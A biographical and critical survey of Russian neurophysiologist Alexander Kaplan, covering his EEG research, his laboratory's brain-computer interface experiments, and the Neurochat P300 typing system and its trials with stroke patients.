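# Alexander Kaplan: Moscow State University neurophysiologist and developer of brain-computer interfaces

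## Who is Alexander Kaplan, and what posts has he held?

Alexander Yakovlevich Kaplan is a Russian neurophysiologist and doctor of biological sciences. He is a professor at Lomonosov Moscow State University, where he heads the Laboratory of Neurophysiology and Neurocomputer Interfaces in the biology faculty. He works on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn measured brain activity into commands for a computer or other device without using muscles. He is known in Russia largely for Neurochat, a typing and messaging system for people who cannot speak or move, and for his frequent lectures and interviews about the brain. He also records the brain activity of meditating Buddhist monks.

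The fullest account of Kaplan's career is in *Кафедра физиологии человека и животных биологического факультета МГУ имени М.В. Ломоносова* (Аббасова, Абрамочкин and colleagues, 2024), a centenary history of his department. Because Kaplan is one of its 26 authors, it is a good source for dates and thesis titles, but a weaker one for claims that he or his laboratory was the first in Russia to do something.

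### How a brain-computer interface works

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. When large numbers of nerve cells near the brain's surface are active together, their currents add up to a voltage that reaches the skin, typically tens of millionths of a volt. The EEG follows changes from one millisecond to the next, but it is poor at showing where they occur because the skull blurs the signal. Each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from a wide area, along with interference from the eyes and facial muscles.

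In his popular essay *Управление «силой мысли»*, Kaplan explains why anyone would want to draw commands from such a poor signal. He writes that the brain has many inputs, from the sense organs and from receptors inside the body, but that muscle is its only output, the only means by which a thought can move an object, put notes on a stave or reach another person. Someone who loses the use of their muscles to a stroke or an injury may still perceive and think but have no way to act on either.

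A BCI gives the brain a substitute output. Electrodes pick up the signal, an amplifier strengthens it, and a computer cuts it into short stretches and measures certain features of each. A classifier, a program trained on the user's own recordings, then decides which command the features indicate, and the device carries it out. In a lecture reported in МК's *Психофизиолог из МГУ рассказал как девушки "попадают" в мозг* (2026), Kaplan gave the example of turning on a television: he calls up a mental image that he associates with it, and the equipment detects that image's trace in the EEG and sends a signal to switch the set on. In practice, EEG systems look for a small number of responses that researchers already know how to detect, and cannot recognise whatever a person pictures. Two of these responses matter most for Kaplan's work.

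One is the P300, a change in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a person sees an item they were watching for. In a P300 speller, letters flash in turn on a screen while the user attends to one of them, often by silently counting its flashes, and the computer types the letter whose flashes evoke the response. The computer detects attention to a letter on the screen and cannot read the word the user has in mind. A single P300 is hard to see against the rest of the EEG, so the program averages the responses to several flashes. If the background varies independently from flash to flash, averaging *n* responses reduces it by a factor of √*n*, so halving the noise takes four times as many flashes and slows typing. In *The power of thought*, a 2011 interview in Programmer Magazine, Kaplan described the method as a search for the letter that produces a clearer peak, and said the speed of writing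 was the problem his group was working on.

The other is motor imagery, which means imagining a movement without making it. At rest, the areas of the brain that control movement and bodily sensation produce a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second. Imagining a hand movement weakens this rhythm mainly over the opposite side of the head, so a classifier can tell left from right and attach a command to each. This method doesn't need a flashing screen, but people usually need practice, and some never produce a change clear enough to use.

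Both methods are non-invasive: they record from outside the skull. Invasive systems use electrodes that a surgeon places on or in the brain. These can pick up individual nerve cells and so offer much finer control, but the operation carries risks. A group at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, wrote in HSE's *About the Laboratory* that, despite many studies, nobody had achieved natural control of a device from non-invasive signals alone. Алешин (2026), in *Нейрофизиолог объяснил, как работают и зачем нужны мозговые импланты*, describes a Chinese patient who regained the use of a hand paralysed for ten years through a chip in the brain and a robotic glove, a combination that the Chinese state has cleared for clinical use. Kaplan's interfaces are non-invasive, so the equipment is cheaper and safer but the signal is worse.

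### Degrees and early posts

Kaplan graduated from the biology faculty's department of human and animal physiology in 1973 and stayed there for postgraduate study under Mark Kirzon (1901–1984), a professor who lectured on the central nervous system. Abbasova and colleagues do not give his year or place of birth, and his life before university is undocumented.

Russia has two levels of research degree. A candidate of sciences has completed a first thesis, usually after postgraduate study. English pages often translate this degree as a PhD, as Lomonosov Psychology Journal's *Kaplan, Alexander Ya* does. The higher degree, doctor of sciences, which many Russian scientists never attempt, requires a second, more substantial thesis based on an independent body of research and normally defended in mid-career.

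Kaplan received his candidate degree in 1977 with a thesis titled, in shortened translation, *The Participation of the Prefrontal Cortex and Brainstem in Modulating Afferent Inflow*. Afferent inflow means the signals travelling from the body to the brain, in this case through the somatosensory system, which handles touch and the position of the limbs. Kaplan wanted to know how the brain regulates these signals. He later specialized in scalp recordings, but for the thesis he placed microelectrodes inside the brains of animals to record single nerve cells and the local voltages around them. Аббасова and colleagues count the thesis among the first to approach the question in this way.

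For several years after that, he was a senior researcher in another department of the same faculty, the department of the physiology of higher nervous activity (Ivan Pavlov's term for the brain processes behind behaviour). His laboratory there studied the comparative physiology and evolution of the sensory systems. The exact dates of the post are missing. In 2011 Kaplan told Programmer Magazine that he had worked in the department of human physiology since his student days. This is only loosely true, because he stayed in the same faculty but changed departments. The 2024 account is preferable because it names the other department and the laboratory.

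He returned in 1986, when the academician Igor Ashmarin took over the department of human and animal physiology, and on his own initiative set up a group there to study the human brain. Before it turned to interfaces, the group studied people whose work involved monitoring incoming information and responding to it. It looked for early bodily signs of mental exhaustion and for drugs that might counter it. Ashmarin asked the group to test Semax, a short protein-like molecule that had made rats more active. From EEG studies in people, the group concluded that Semax improved mental performance and helped protect against lack of oxygen. Аббасова and colleagues give no numbers for these studies, so their account is better evidence of Kaplan's part in the work than of the strength of the effect. Russian doctors now use the drug after strokes, among other things. In 2002 the team that developed it,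 led by Ashmarin and including Kaplan, received a Russian government prize for science and technology.

He earned the higher degree for research on the EEG itself. Brain activity changes over time, but common methods of analysis assume that the signal is stationary, meaning that its average, spread and mix of rhythms stay the same throughout the stretch under study. Kaplan's group proposed that an EEG consists of short, nearly stationary segments with abrupt transitions between them, each segment reflecting a separate operation of the brain in particular regions of the cortex. A 1998 paper by Kaplan and three co-authors, listed among his publications on Math-Net.Ru's *Kaplan, Aleksandr Yakovlevich*, offered a nonparametric method for finding these transitions, one that does not require the signal to follow a statistical distribution chosen in advance. Such methods generally compute a statistic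 before and after each possible dividing point and put a boundary where the two values differ most. According to Аббасова and colleagues, segmentation made EEG analysis substantially more sensitive.

Kaplan defended his doctoral thesis, *Nonstationary EEG*, in 1999, twenty-two years after his first thesis. Russian doctoral candidates often have an academic consultant, but no name is on record for his. He received the title of professor in 2000. In Russia, a scholar keeps this title for life, and it is separate from the post of professor in a department. It is unclear when Kaplan first held such a post, but he had one by 2019, when two notices on the faculty's website, Биологический факультет МГУ's *Подумать только* (2019) and Биологический факультет МГУ's *Сплести нейросети* (2019), listed him as professor of the department of human and animal physiology.

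### The laboratory

In the early 2000s Kaplan moved from describing the EEG to using it. He told Programmer Magazine that he had wanted to test how well his group understood the electrical signals it was recording by seeing whether a person could learn to control them. An experiment in which the EEG changed the colour of a screen led to an article in 2005. In 2007 the new head of the department, Andrei Kamensky, and the dean, Mikhail Kirpichnikov, backed Kaplan's proposal for a laboratory. Аббасова and colleagues call it the first of its kind in Russia. Kaplan said in 2011 that several Russian teams had taken up such projects only in recent years, which is consistent with his having started early but does not prove that his laboratory was the first.

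The laboratory's name varies slightly between sources. Аббасова and colleagues use "neurocomputer interfaces", which also appears on the faculty's website, in Биологический факультет МГУ's *Мозг ищет партнера. Человеку необходим искусственный интеллект* (2020), and in a survey of Russian laboratories, *Приложение 4. Российские лаборатории в области нейроэлектроники и НКТ*. A companion list of scientists, *Приложение В. Учёные в области нейроэлектроники и НКТ*, uses the shorter "neurointerfaces", the everyday Russian word for BCIs. The two lists describe the same laboratory under the same head, so the shorter form is an abbreviation and there was no second laboratory or change of name.

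The laboratory is small. It had 15 people, five of them researchers and the rest postgraduates and students, according to the list of scientists, which mentions a patent of February 2014 and so dates from then or later. Ilya Ganin, Anatoly Vasilyev, Nikolai Syrov and Lev Yakovlev trained there as students and now continue its research, either on its staff or as collaborators from the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a private university outside Moscow.

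Its money has come mostly from public grants. In 2011 Kaplan said its funders were the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, then the main state fund for university science, and the Bortnik Foundation, which supports small technology companies. He had recently shown a BCI puzzle at an exhibition held during President Dmitry Medvedev's visit to the university. He said managers of Skolkovo, the government's innovation centre, had advised him to join their project, and Skolkovo later became a funder. Аббасова and colleagues also list the Russian Science Foundation, the National Technology Initiative (a state programme for new markets) and a separate fund for the humanities. They count 15 large projects since 2007 but give no sums.

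The same authors credit the laboratory with more than 120 articles in highly rated journals, 16 candidate theses and six patents since 2007. Their biography of Kaplan gives the same three figures for him, so it is impossible to separate his personal output from his group's. The university made him an honoured research fellow in 2012 and in 2020 gave him the Lomonosov Prize, its highest award, for ten years of work on the theory, testing and practical use of neurointerfaces.

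Kaplan still ran the laboratory in the autumn of 2026. МК named him as its head on 8 June. Monavista Daily's *Ученые объяснили, почему монахи лучше всего подходят для изучения состояний ума* (2026), which drew on an interview with the news site Gazeta.Ru, did the same on 19 September. A day later, Life.ru's *«Где я ещё возьму таких испытуемых»* (2026), based on the same interview, called him only a professor at the university.

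### Other affiliations, and the 2011 interview

In 2011, Programmer Magazine described him as scientific director of BCI projects at both the university and the Kurchatov centre, a national research institute in Moscow that grew out of the Soviet atomic programme and later moved into biology and cognitive science. A 2020 research paper also lists him as affiliated with the Higher School of Economics and with Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University in Kaliningrad. Аббасова and colleagues mention none of these three institutions in their biography. The dates of these appointments are undocumented, as is whether they were salaried posts or partnerships on particular projects. Nothing suggests that any of them replaced his position at Moscow State University.

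The 2011 interview is also the best source for how Kaplan saw his job. He said his official duty as a researcher was to discover the laws of nature. He mainly taught his own graduate students, but also gave lectures and practical classes. Asked what he would change in Russian science, he called for compulsory international review of grant applications. He also thought that more money and new institutes would achieve little without an infrastructure to get both to the right place at the right time. His laboratory developed its own circuits, algorithms and programs but used foreign electronic components, and he expected that commercial production would have to go to China. He hoped to spend more time on research of his own choosing and less on commissioned work, but conceded that the commissions paid for the rest.

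## What did his laboratory discover about controlling devices with brain signals?

A classifier learns from a user's earlier recordings, so it works well only when new recordings resemble the old ones. But EEG rhythms strengthen and weaken within a fraction of a second, and they also drift over minutes as the user tires. Kaplan had spent years describing these changes before he tried to extract commands from the EEG, and other researchers have cited that earlier work more than his papers on interfaces.

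### The changing EEG

Exaly's *Alexander Ya Kaplan* (2024) lists 28 of his papers, with 992 citations in total. The most cited, with 233, is a 2005 review by Kaplan, Fingelkurts and colleagues, *Nonstationary nature of the brain activity as revealed by EEG/MEG*. The next paper has 73. The review objected to the habit of averaging brain recordings over long stretches, because an average hides the changes that make the EEG non-stationary. One healthy volunteer's EEG looked "flat" when averaged, with no visible peak in the alpha rhythm (7 to 13 cycles a second). When the researchers cut the same recording into short pieces, they found a wide range of alpha strengths.

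To cut the recording, the program first keeps one band of frequencies and discards the sign of the signal, leaving only its size. It then averages the signal in two sliding windows, a short one that follows quick changes and a long one that gives the prevailing level. It marks a possible boundary wherever the two averages cross. It keeps the mark only if the signal is significantly stronger or weaker afterwards and, to exclude brief spikes, only if the two averages stay apart for the next five data points (about 40 milliseconds at the sampling rate used).

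In 80 one-minute recordings of healthy men resting with their eyes closed, the program found 200 to 270 alpha segments a minute, or roughly one every quarter of a second. To check that the segments were real, the researchers randomly shuffled the individual values in some recordings. Signal strength varied by 20–30% within the real segments and by 50–60% within the shuffled ones. This test is fairly easy to pass because shuffling destroys all continuity in the signal. Random noise put through the same alpha filter would have been a harder comparison, because it also rises and falls in strength several times a second.

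Ten seconds of EEG may contain forty segments, and a program that averages across them may produce a description of brain activity that fits none of them. This is a clear difficulty for brain-computer interfaces, although the review did not discuss them. One way around it is to measure the brain's response to an event whose timing the computer controls, as the P300 speller does.

### The colour experiment

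Kaplan's first interface, described in *Unconscious operant conditioning in the paradigm of brain-computer interface* (Kaplan, Lim and colleagues, 2005), used features of the EEG rhythms to set the red, green and blue values of a computer screen's colour. The researchers told fifteen participants only to look at the screen, and did not tell them that their own brain activity was changing it.

At first the screen showed a variety of shades, but it gradually settled towards one main shade, within a palette that differed from person to person. This did not happen in control experiments with simulated feedback. The researchers also varied which EEG rhythm controlled which colour, but this did not affect the individual colour patterns. They suggested that the cause was operant conditioning, in which a reward makes the behaviour that led to it more frequent. The reward would be a comfortable shade,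 and the behaviour would be a pattern of brain activity that the person was unaware of.

The two checks help to rule out drowsiness as the explanation. People who stare at a screen get drowsy, which could make the EEG more uniform and so narrow the range of colours. But drowsiness should also narrow the range under simulated feedback, and it should lead to a different colour when the connection changes. The evidence for a preference is weaker, because a drift towards one shade does not show that the person liked it. Showing that would take a separate measure, such as asking each person to rank the shades. Kaplan made a stronger claim in 2011, when he told Programmer Magazine that the equipment had let the brain select its preferred colour without its owner's knowledge.

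The method had drawbacks as a means of control. Kaplan and four co-authors acknowledged in *N1 Wave in the P300 BCI Is Not Sensitive* (Shishkin, Ganin and colleagues, 2009) that this kind of learning was slow. Also, no one in the experiment had chosen a colour and then produced it, which a person operating a device needs to do.

### The P300 speller

For typing, the laboratory adopted a method that Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin published in 1988. The method attracted little attention for many years, but by 2009 it was becoming one of the most popular kinds of BCI, partly because users need almost no training.

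The screen shows a grid of characters, usually six by six. The computer lights up whole rows and columns in random order, so 12 flashes cover all 36 characters, and two of the 12 include the letter the user wants. The user silently counts the flashes of that letter. After each flash, the program scores a short stretch of EEG from several electrodes. The score is typically a weighted sum, **w**·**x**, where **x** is the list of measured voltages and **w** is the list of their weights. The program learns the weights beforehand, in a calibration session in which the user attends to specified letters. It then averages the scores from repeated flashes of each row and column, and selects the letter where the row and column with the highest averages cross.

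Shishkin and colleagues started a new flash every 188 milliseconds, so one full cycle of rows and columns took about 2.3 seconds. Selecting a single letter took 11 seconds with five cycles and would take 34 seconds with the 15 cycles common in other laboratories. A stronger or more distinctive brain response would allow fewer cycles.

Shishkin and colleagues examined the N1, a negative wave over the back of the head that comes before the P300. Other groups had noticed that it improved accuracy, but some suspected that it only reflected the extra light reaching the centre of the eye when the user looked straight at a flashing letter. Ten volunteers aged 19 to 23 therefore used two grids. In one, dark grey letters on black flashed white, as usual. In the other, grey letters on a light grey background darkened just enough for the change to be visible. The N1 was almost the same size in both,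 with no significant difference at any of the six electrode sites compared. It was much smaller when letters appeared one after another in the middle of the screen, so that the user had to recognise the letter and could not rely on its position.

The researchers concluded that the N1 depended on attention to a place and could not be explained by looking at the target. The first conclusion is reasonable, although ten people are too few to show that two responses are equal. The experiment did not support the second, because the volunteers were free to look at the letter in both conditions. It separated the N1 from the effect of brightness, but not from the effect of gaze. Four years later, in *A P300-based Brain-Computer Interface with Stimuli on Moving Objects*, Ganin, Shishkin and Kaplan (2013) cited newer work by other groups in which the N1 disappeared when people did not look at the target,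 and accepted that it was therefore useless to the most severely paralysed patients. For people who can direct their eyes, the N1 remained a helpful addition, and designers had more freedom in choosing colours.

### Moving targets and eye movements

Ganin, Shishkin and Kaplan tested whether the flashing items had to stay in fixed positions. In an earlier experiment, they had moved the entire grid across the screen. Accuracy held up at 5 and 10 degrees of visual angle per second and fell slightly at 20. In the 2013 study, nine balls, each carrying a fragment of a photograph, bounced independently around the screen at 5.4 degrees per second, and the player had to select them to assemble the picture. The researchers knew of no earlier published test of this kind.

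Twelve healthy volunteers played in four sessions on different days. For six of them, the program chose after each ball had flashed once, which took 1.1 seconds. For the other six, it chose after each ball had flashed three times, which took 3.4 seconds. Random guessing would be correct 11% of the time.

| Flashes per ball | Accuracy, first attempts only | Accuracy, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 52% |
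| Three | 81% | 74% |

The abstract gives only the higher figures. Ganin and colleagues had a reason to prefer them, because the player had to try the same ball again after a mistake, so a ball with an especially bright or featureless picture could lower the average. But a person using such a system would have to deal with the difficult items too, so the figures for all attempts better reflect that experience.

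The study had no comparison group with still targets, so it cannot show how much the movement reduced accuracy. The researchers pointed to another group's game with still targets, which reached 66% accuracy after one flash, but that game used a different classifier and calibration. They had hoped that quick feedback would teach players to produce clearer responses, but accuracy did not improve significantly over the four sessions. Players started each round with a mouse click and followed the ball with their eyes, two things that many paralysed people cannot do.

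Programmer Magazine told its readers in 2011 not to confuse Kaplan's interface with systems that track the direction of gaze. A P300 speller takes its commands from the EEG and needs no camera, but it still depends on gaze. Users normally look at the letter they want, and accuracy drops steeply if they attend to it while looking elsewhere.

In *Движения глаз человека при наборе текста в интерфейсе мозг-компьютер* (2018), Pronina, Grigoryan and Kaplan used a camera to track the eyes of sixteen healthy people as they typed the same text in five sessions with a brain-computer interface. The letters ranged from 1.22 to 2.43 degrees across, and the gaps between them also varied. Participants were deliberately not told to look at the target letter, but they did so anyway, for an average of about 14 seconds per letter when the letters were small and 21 seconds when they were large. Some of that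 difference may come from the measurement, since the area counted as on target was larger for larger letters.

Neither size nor spacing had a significant effect on typing accuracy or on the P300. Pronina and colleagues inferred that a speller could work on a small phone screen without losing accuracy, at least within the range of sizes tested. They warned that the study had too little statistical power to rule out an effect on the P300. The study also did not test whether anyone could type without moving their eyes, so it is unclear how well the system would work for patients who have lost control of their eye movements.

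Another experiment from 2018, summarised in the Lomonosov Psychology Journal, tested whether the same signals could reveal an interest that the user had not been told to express. Fourteen people watched a series of faces, one in six of them emotional. The program picked out the emotional face in more than a third of cases, over twice the rate expected by chance. The effect is real, but far too unreliable for judging what any one person is interested in.

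### Motor imagery and moving objects

Visitors and journalists who came to the laboratory around 2011 mostly saw people drive a toy car and assemble puzzles through EEG commands. Such demonstrations show that the whole chain from electrode to device works, but without a count of errors they give little indication of how well it works. In *Studying the Ability to Control Human Phantom Fingers in P300 Brain-Computer Interface*, Kaplan, Zhigulskaya and Kirjanov tested whether a person could move a chosen finger of a model hand by attending to a light on that finger. The user selects a finger much as users of other P300 interfaces select a letter, and does not have to imagine moving it.

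Imagined movement may be more useful in rehabilitation, because it exercises the brain's movement areas. In *Assessing motor imagery in brain-computer interface training*, Vasilyev, Liburkina and colleagues (2017) questioned the usual assumption that a BCI improves this exercise by showing patients at once whether their attempt has registered. They accepted that a BCI was a convenient and motivating way to practise, but controlling one well may not be the same as imagining movement well, so they compared the psychological and physiological signs of motor imagery.

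In the laboratory's experiments from this period, a person's accuracy with the BCI correlated closely with the behaviour of the EEG rhythm over the movement areas. It did not correlate with the rise in motor cortex excitability during imagined movement, which the researchers measured by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses. Even the people with the lowest accuracy showed a significant rise. A therapist who judged patients by their BCI scores might therefore give up on some who were doing the exercise properly but had a weak rhythm.

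Patients can learn to control a brain-computer interface by imagining movements. In *Brain—computer interface-based motor imagery training for patients with neurological movement disorders*, by Liburkina, Vasilyev and colleagues, all the participants reached high accuracy with two commands after three or more training sessions. Their accuracy does not show whether they then moved better in daily life.

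### Priority, and the state of the field in 2026

Kaplan said in 2011 that he had patents in this field, but he credited others with starting it. He told Programmer Magazine that the first attempts began in Germany in the 1980s, with completely paralysed people who learned to move a cursor and answer "yes" or "no", and that dozens of foreign laboratories had been working in the field for 15 years. His account leaves out American research, including Farwell and Donchin's speller. *Brain-Computer Communication*, a 2001 paper by Kübler, Kotchoubey and colleagues in Germany and the United States, reviewed a range of systems for patients who were paralysed but mentally active, four years before Kaplan's colour experiment was published.

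Kaplan was early to BCI research in Russia. Shishkin and colleagues counted only two BCI papers in Russian journals by late 2009, published in 2007 and 2008. Kaplan was an author of neither, but his 2005 article in an international journal preceded both. He can fairly be called a pioneer in the sense that he helped establish this research in Russia. Internationally, his group joined a field that others had founded and made useful additions to their methods.

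Those additions belong to an earlier period of the field. Researchers increasingly use large neural networks that learn jointly from brain signals and the regularities of language. SecurityLab's *Мысли вместо клавиатуры* (2026) describes a prominent example, Brain2Qwerty. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised sentences and typed them on an ordinary keyboard while equipment outside the head recorded their brain activity. One part of the network looked for patterns in half-second pieces of the recording, another compared them across the whole sentence, and a language model then corrected unlikely letters.

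With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses a helmet of sensors to detect the brain's weak magnetic fields, the network got an average of 29% of characters wrong, and 18% for the best participant. With EEG, it got 65% wrong. With MEG, it also reconstructed some sentences perfectly, including some that had not appeared in its training. Kaplan's interfaces use EEG, which is far cheaper and more portable than MEG.

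Brain2Qwerty removes the flashing grid and the long wait for each letter, but it decoded brain activity that accompanied volunteers' physical key presses. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a person who intends to type but cannot move, or that it can decode unspoken thoughts. The most accurate systems still require surgery. For a paralysed person with only an EEG headset, choosing from flashing letters is slow but remains the more dependable way to write.

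## What is Neurochat, and how well does it work for patients?

Neurochat is a P300 typing and messaging system with an EEG headset and software for an ordinary computer. It grew out of the laboratory's work on spellers and is the best-known attempt to turn that work into a product. It is intended for people who have lost speech and movement through a stroke, a brain or spinal injury, multiple sclerosis, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

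### The company and Kaplan's part in it

The project began in 2016, according to ICT.Moscow's catalogue entry *Neurochat* and the company's PR director, Alesya Chichinkina, in NR Times' *A Russian revolution in neuro tech* (2019). Chichinkina put the total investment at about £1.8 million, 40% of it from the government. Some of the public money came from the National Technology Initiative, under a programme called Neuronet that aims to create a Russian market in neurotechnology. The Initiative's fund also helped pay for the main patient trial, which Ganin, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in *Text Typing in Patients with Post-Stroke Aphasia*.

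RUSSOFT's *Smart neurointerface to aid physically impaired* (2019) names Neurotrend, a Moscow firm, as the developer of Neurochat, while other accounts name a company also called Neurochat. Natalia Galkina has led both companies. HSE University quotes her as chief executive of Neurotrend, and Craft's *NeuroChat*, a business database entry, lists her as chief executive of Neurochat, with Alexander Luzhin as president and head of research and Yuri Mustafin as technical director.

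Chichinkina said Kaplan was the project's scientific supervisor. He may also have had a financial interest. MEPhI's *Social networks to be accessible for people with disabilities* (2017), a news item from a Moscow engineering university, calls him a co-owner, though it misspells his name as "Kaplun". The size of any stake is undocumented, as is whether he still holds one.

The patents suggest how the work was divided. Patenton's *Method for Rehabilitation of Cognitive Functions in Patients with Focal Brain Lesions* (2021) lists related patents with their inventors. Kaplan is the first of seven inventors on a 2016 patent for selecting commands from brain activity, which also names Ganin and other colleagues from his research papers. On a 2018 patent for the whole communication system, Galkina and Luzhin come first and Kaplan last. The order of names is weak evidence, but it fits Chichinkina's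 account, in which the university supplied the science and the company had the harder job of making something people would use. Her example was the diary function, which was easy to add, but nobody in the laboratory had known users wanted it until they asked for it in a survey.

### The headset and software

The headset is wireless and runs for up to eight hours on one charge. Someone has to put gel on the user's scalp before fitting it, so a paralysed person cannot use the system without a helper. Galkina told HSE University that gel electrodes still gave the most reliable contact with the skin, and that existing alternatives did not fully solve the problems of comfort and accuracy.

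After a calibration session, the user picks letters from a flashing grid. The software can speak the finished text aloud, send it as a text message or post it to a social network. It also offers a news feed and translation into the other person's language, and RUSSOFT mentions automatic text correction. These functions matter a lot to someone typing one letter at a time, but researchers have mostly measured the typing itself.

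### Was it a world first?

In June 2017 MEPhI announced that Russia would soon begin testing the world's first device for paralysed people to exchange messages on Facebook and two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. The announcement quotes Kaplan only on what the system would do, so the "world's first" claim may not have been his.

If the claim is about typing with brain signals, it is wrong by almost thirty years, since Farwell and Donchin published their speller in 1988. Neurochat was not the first such system for patients either. Ganin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 paper by Sellers and Donchin on tests with ALS patients, a 2016 study in which four people with aphasia typed quite accurately, and a 2017 paper on a P300 web browser for severely disabled people. Users of such a browser could, at least in principle, open a social network.

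That leaves a much narrower claim about software integration, that nobody had previously built these particular social networks into a P300 speller. This may be true, but it was premature for Facebook, one of the three networks. NR Times reported in 2019 that Facebook was still unavailable because it prohibited certain types of integration.

### The 2020 trial

Ganin, Kim and colleagues tested Neurochat at a Moscow hospital centre for speech disorders and rehabilitation. The 19 patients, aged 35 to 75, had all had a stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery, which supplies the main language areas in most people. For half of them, the stroke had happened less than 77 days earlier. Almost all had aphasia, an impairment of speaking or understanding language caused by brain damage. (The paper's breakdown by type of speech disorder adds up to 20 people, an error that it does not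 explain.)

Each patient attended 6 to 11 sessions, one every working day. The screen showed the Russian alphabet and some symbols in a grid of nine rows and five columns. Eight electrodes recorded from the back half of the head. For calibration, a red frame marked 18 cells in turn. Some patients could no longer count the flashes reliably after their stroke, so they silently repeated a short word such as "yes" or "hooray" instead.

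The patient then copied five-letter nouns from a printed card. The program flashed as many times as it needed to reach a high enough probability for one letter, then displayed that letter and moved on after five seconds. Patients did not correct their mistakes. Fitting the electrodes and calibrating took 22 minutes of an average 37-minute session, longer than the 12 minutes that RUSSOFT reported or the 5 to 10 minutes of calibration in NR Times.

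Eighteen of the 19 patients learned to type, although the paper gives no threshold for having learned. Most of the improvement came in the first five sessions, by which time accuracy had reached 87.9% and the time per letter had fallen to 37.3 seconds. After that, both measures fluctuated. Healthy people generally do not improve with practice on a P300 speller, and the players in the laboratory's moving-ball game did not improve either. Ganin and colleagues suggest that stroke patients differ because they have more trouble with instructions, attention and fatigue, so their early sessions understate what they can do. A clinic that gave up after one session would have rejected the system for some people who could have learned to use it.

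The number of letters per session also doubled, but this figure partly reflects the rules of the trial. The researchers asked patients to type at least three words (15 letters) and offered six (30 letters) to those who had the time and motivation, with nine in rare cases. Patients averaged 14.5 letters in the first session, close to the minimum, and 30.5 in the last, close to the usual maximum. The increase shows that patients could keep going for longer, but it is little evidence of how much they could type without a limit.

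### How fast is that?

Each flash lasted 160 milliseconds, followed by a 60-millisecond gap. One round of the grid took 14 flashes, one for each row and column, so it lasted about 3.1 seconds. By the tenth session, patients needed 38.9 seconds per letter, or about 1.5 letters a minute. If that time includes the five-second pause, the program used about 11 rounds per letter, compared with five during calibration.

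Speed and accuracy both matter, and researchers often combine them in a single figure, the number of bits of information in each selection:

B = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of symbols and *P* is the proportion of correct selections. The first term is the information each selection would carry if there were no errors, which is 5.5 bits for 45 symbols. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that errors introduce. At the accuracy of the first session, a selection carried 2.5 bits, and by the tenth it carried 4.7. Dividing by the time per selection gives 2.5 and 7.2 bits a minute, nearly a threefold increase. The formula assumes that people use all 45 symbols equally often and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong symbols. Neither is true of real typing, so the result is best used to compare sessions.

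Another way to combine the two is to calculate how long each correct letter would take if patients had to delete their errors. A correct selection adds one letter, and a wrong one sets the text back one step because it has to be deleted. If the delete command is as slow and error-prone as any other, the average progress per selection is 2*P* − 1 letters.

| | First session | Tenth session |
|---|---|---|
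| Accuracy | 63.2% | 92.1% |
| Time per selection | 60.6 seconds | 38.9 seconds |
| Letters per session | 14.5 | 30.5 |
| Information rate | 2.5 bits a minute | 7.2 bits a minute |
| Time per correct letter, with deletions | 3 minutes 50 seconds | 46 seconds |

By this measure, practice made the system about five times faster, and in the first session it was nearly useless for writing. Even the later speed is far below the company's goal. In 2017 MEPhI reported a speed of five or six characters a minute and a hope of reaching one per second. Evgeny Chepin, a computer scientist there, thought this would require long training by the user. Training could not produce that speed on the grid used in the trial, because one round of flashes takes three seconds. Ganin and colleagues point to two causes of the slower results in hospital: the large grid and patients' wandering attention, which made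 the program wait longer before choosing.

### Who the trial leaves out

The patients had mild or moderate aphasia, and all of them could follow spoken instructions, give short spoken answers, and do some simple reading and writing. The trial therefore shows that people with these impairments can learn to operate a P300 speller, but not that fully paralysed people can, the group for whom the company first promoted the device. Because patients were told to look at the target letter, the trial also does not show whether Neurochat would work for someone who cannot direct their eyes.

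Copying a word from a card is also easier than writing one's own. People with aphasia often know what they want to say but cannot find or spell the word, and no keyboard solves that problem. After finishing the set words, some patients asked if they could write their own text, but the researchers did not count the results.

The selection of patients probably helped too. The researchers chose people who were highly motivated to recover and excluded anyone who tired easily or had diabetes, epilepsy or a previous stroke. This was a sensible way to keep the group uniform, but many stroke patients would not have qualified.

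The averages are also questionable, because Ganin and colleagues present and test the results as if all 19 patients had completed ten sessions. The patients attended 8.8 on average and reached the typing stage in only 7.9, and the researchers do not explain how they filled the gaps. If patients who struggled tended to leave earlier or fail calibration, the averages for later sessions would overstate a typical patient's progress. This is less of a concern for the large gains between the first and fifth sessions, because every patient attended at least six.

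Some of the people who tested Neurochat were also involved in making it. Galkina's affiliation in the paper is the Neurochat company, and Luzhin, another author, was later listed as its president. Kaplan gives only academic affiliations, though MEPhI had called him a co-owner three years earlier. These ties don't make the results wrong, and typing accuracy is hard to distort when the program records each letter. They could more easily have influenced the choice of patients and how much the paper makes of their other improvements.

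### Does it improve attention and memory?

Patients did better on several psychological tests after the course. Their average score on a test of planning and self-control rose from 14.2 to 16.3. Eleven of the 17 who took an attention test, which involves finding numbers in a jumbled table, became more efficient at it. Patients also forgot fewer words from a list. Those who typed more accurately tended to do better on the attention test.

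None of these gains can be credited to Neurochat, because there was no control group. Most of the patients were in the first months after a stroke, when people often recover considerably on their own. They were also receiving about three hours of cognitive rehabilitation a day and two speech therapy lessons, and they had seen the tests before. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present their study as a pilot. They write that the lack of controls, for technical and ethical reasons, is usually the main problem with such studies. They say future work should compare patients who use the system with similar patients who do not, who do similar tasks without it, or who use it without seeing the results.

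In a later randomised trial, Fateeva, Kushnir and colleagues (2024) assigned 30 stroke patients to either ten days of typing exercises or standard rehabilitation. Their article, *Rehabilitation of Patients with Post-Stroke Cognitive Impairments*, does not name the product, but two of its four authors are inventors, with Kaplan and Galkina, on a 2021 patent that describes the same ten-day course with Neurochat. The article declares no conflict of interest.

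The main measure was the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test scored out of 30. The total rose from 20.7 to 22.7 in the group that used the interface and from 20.9 to 22.3 in the other group, a difference of about half a point. The researchers put more weight on the attention part of the test, where the first group rose from 2.3 to 5.2 while the second fell from 5.9 to 4.2. But the maximum score for attention is six, so the second group had almost no room to improve, while the first had plenty.

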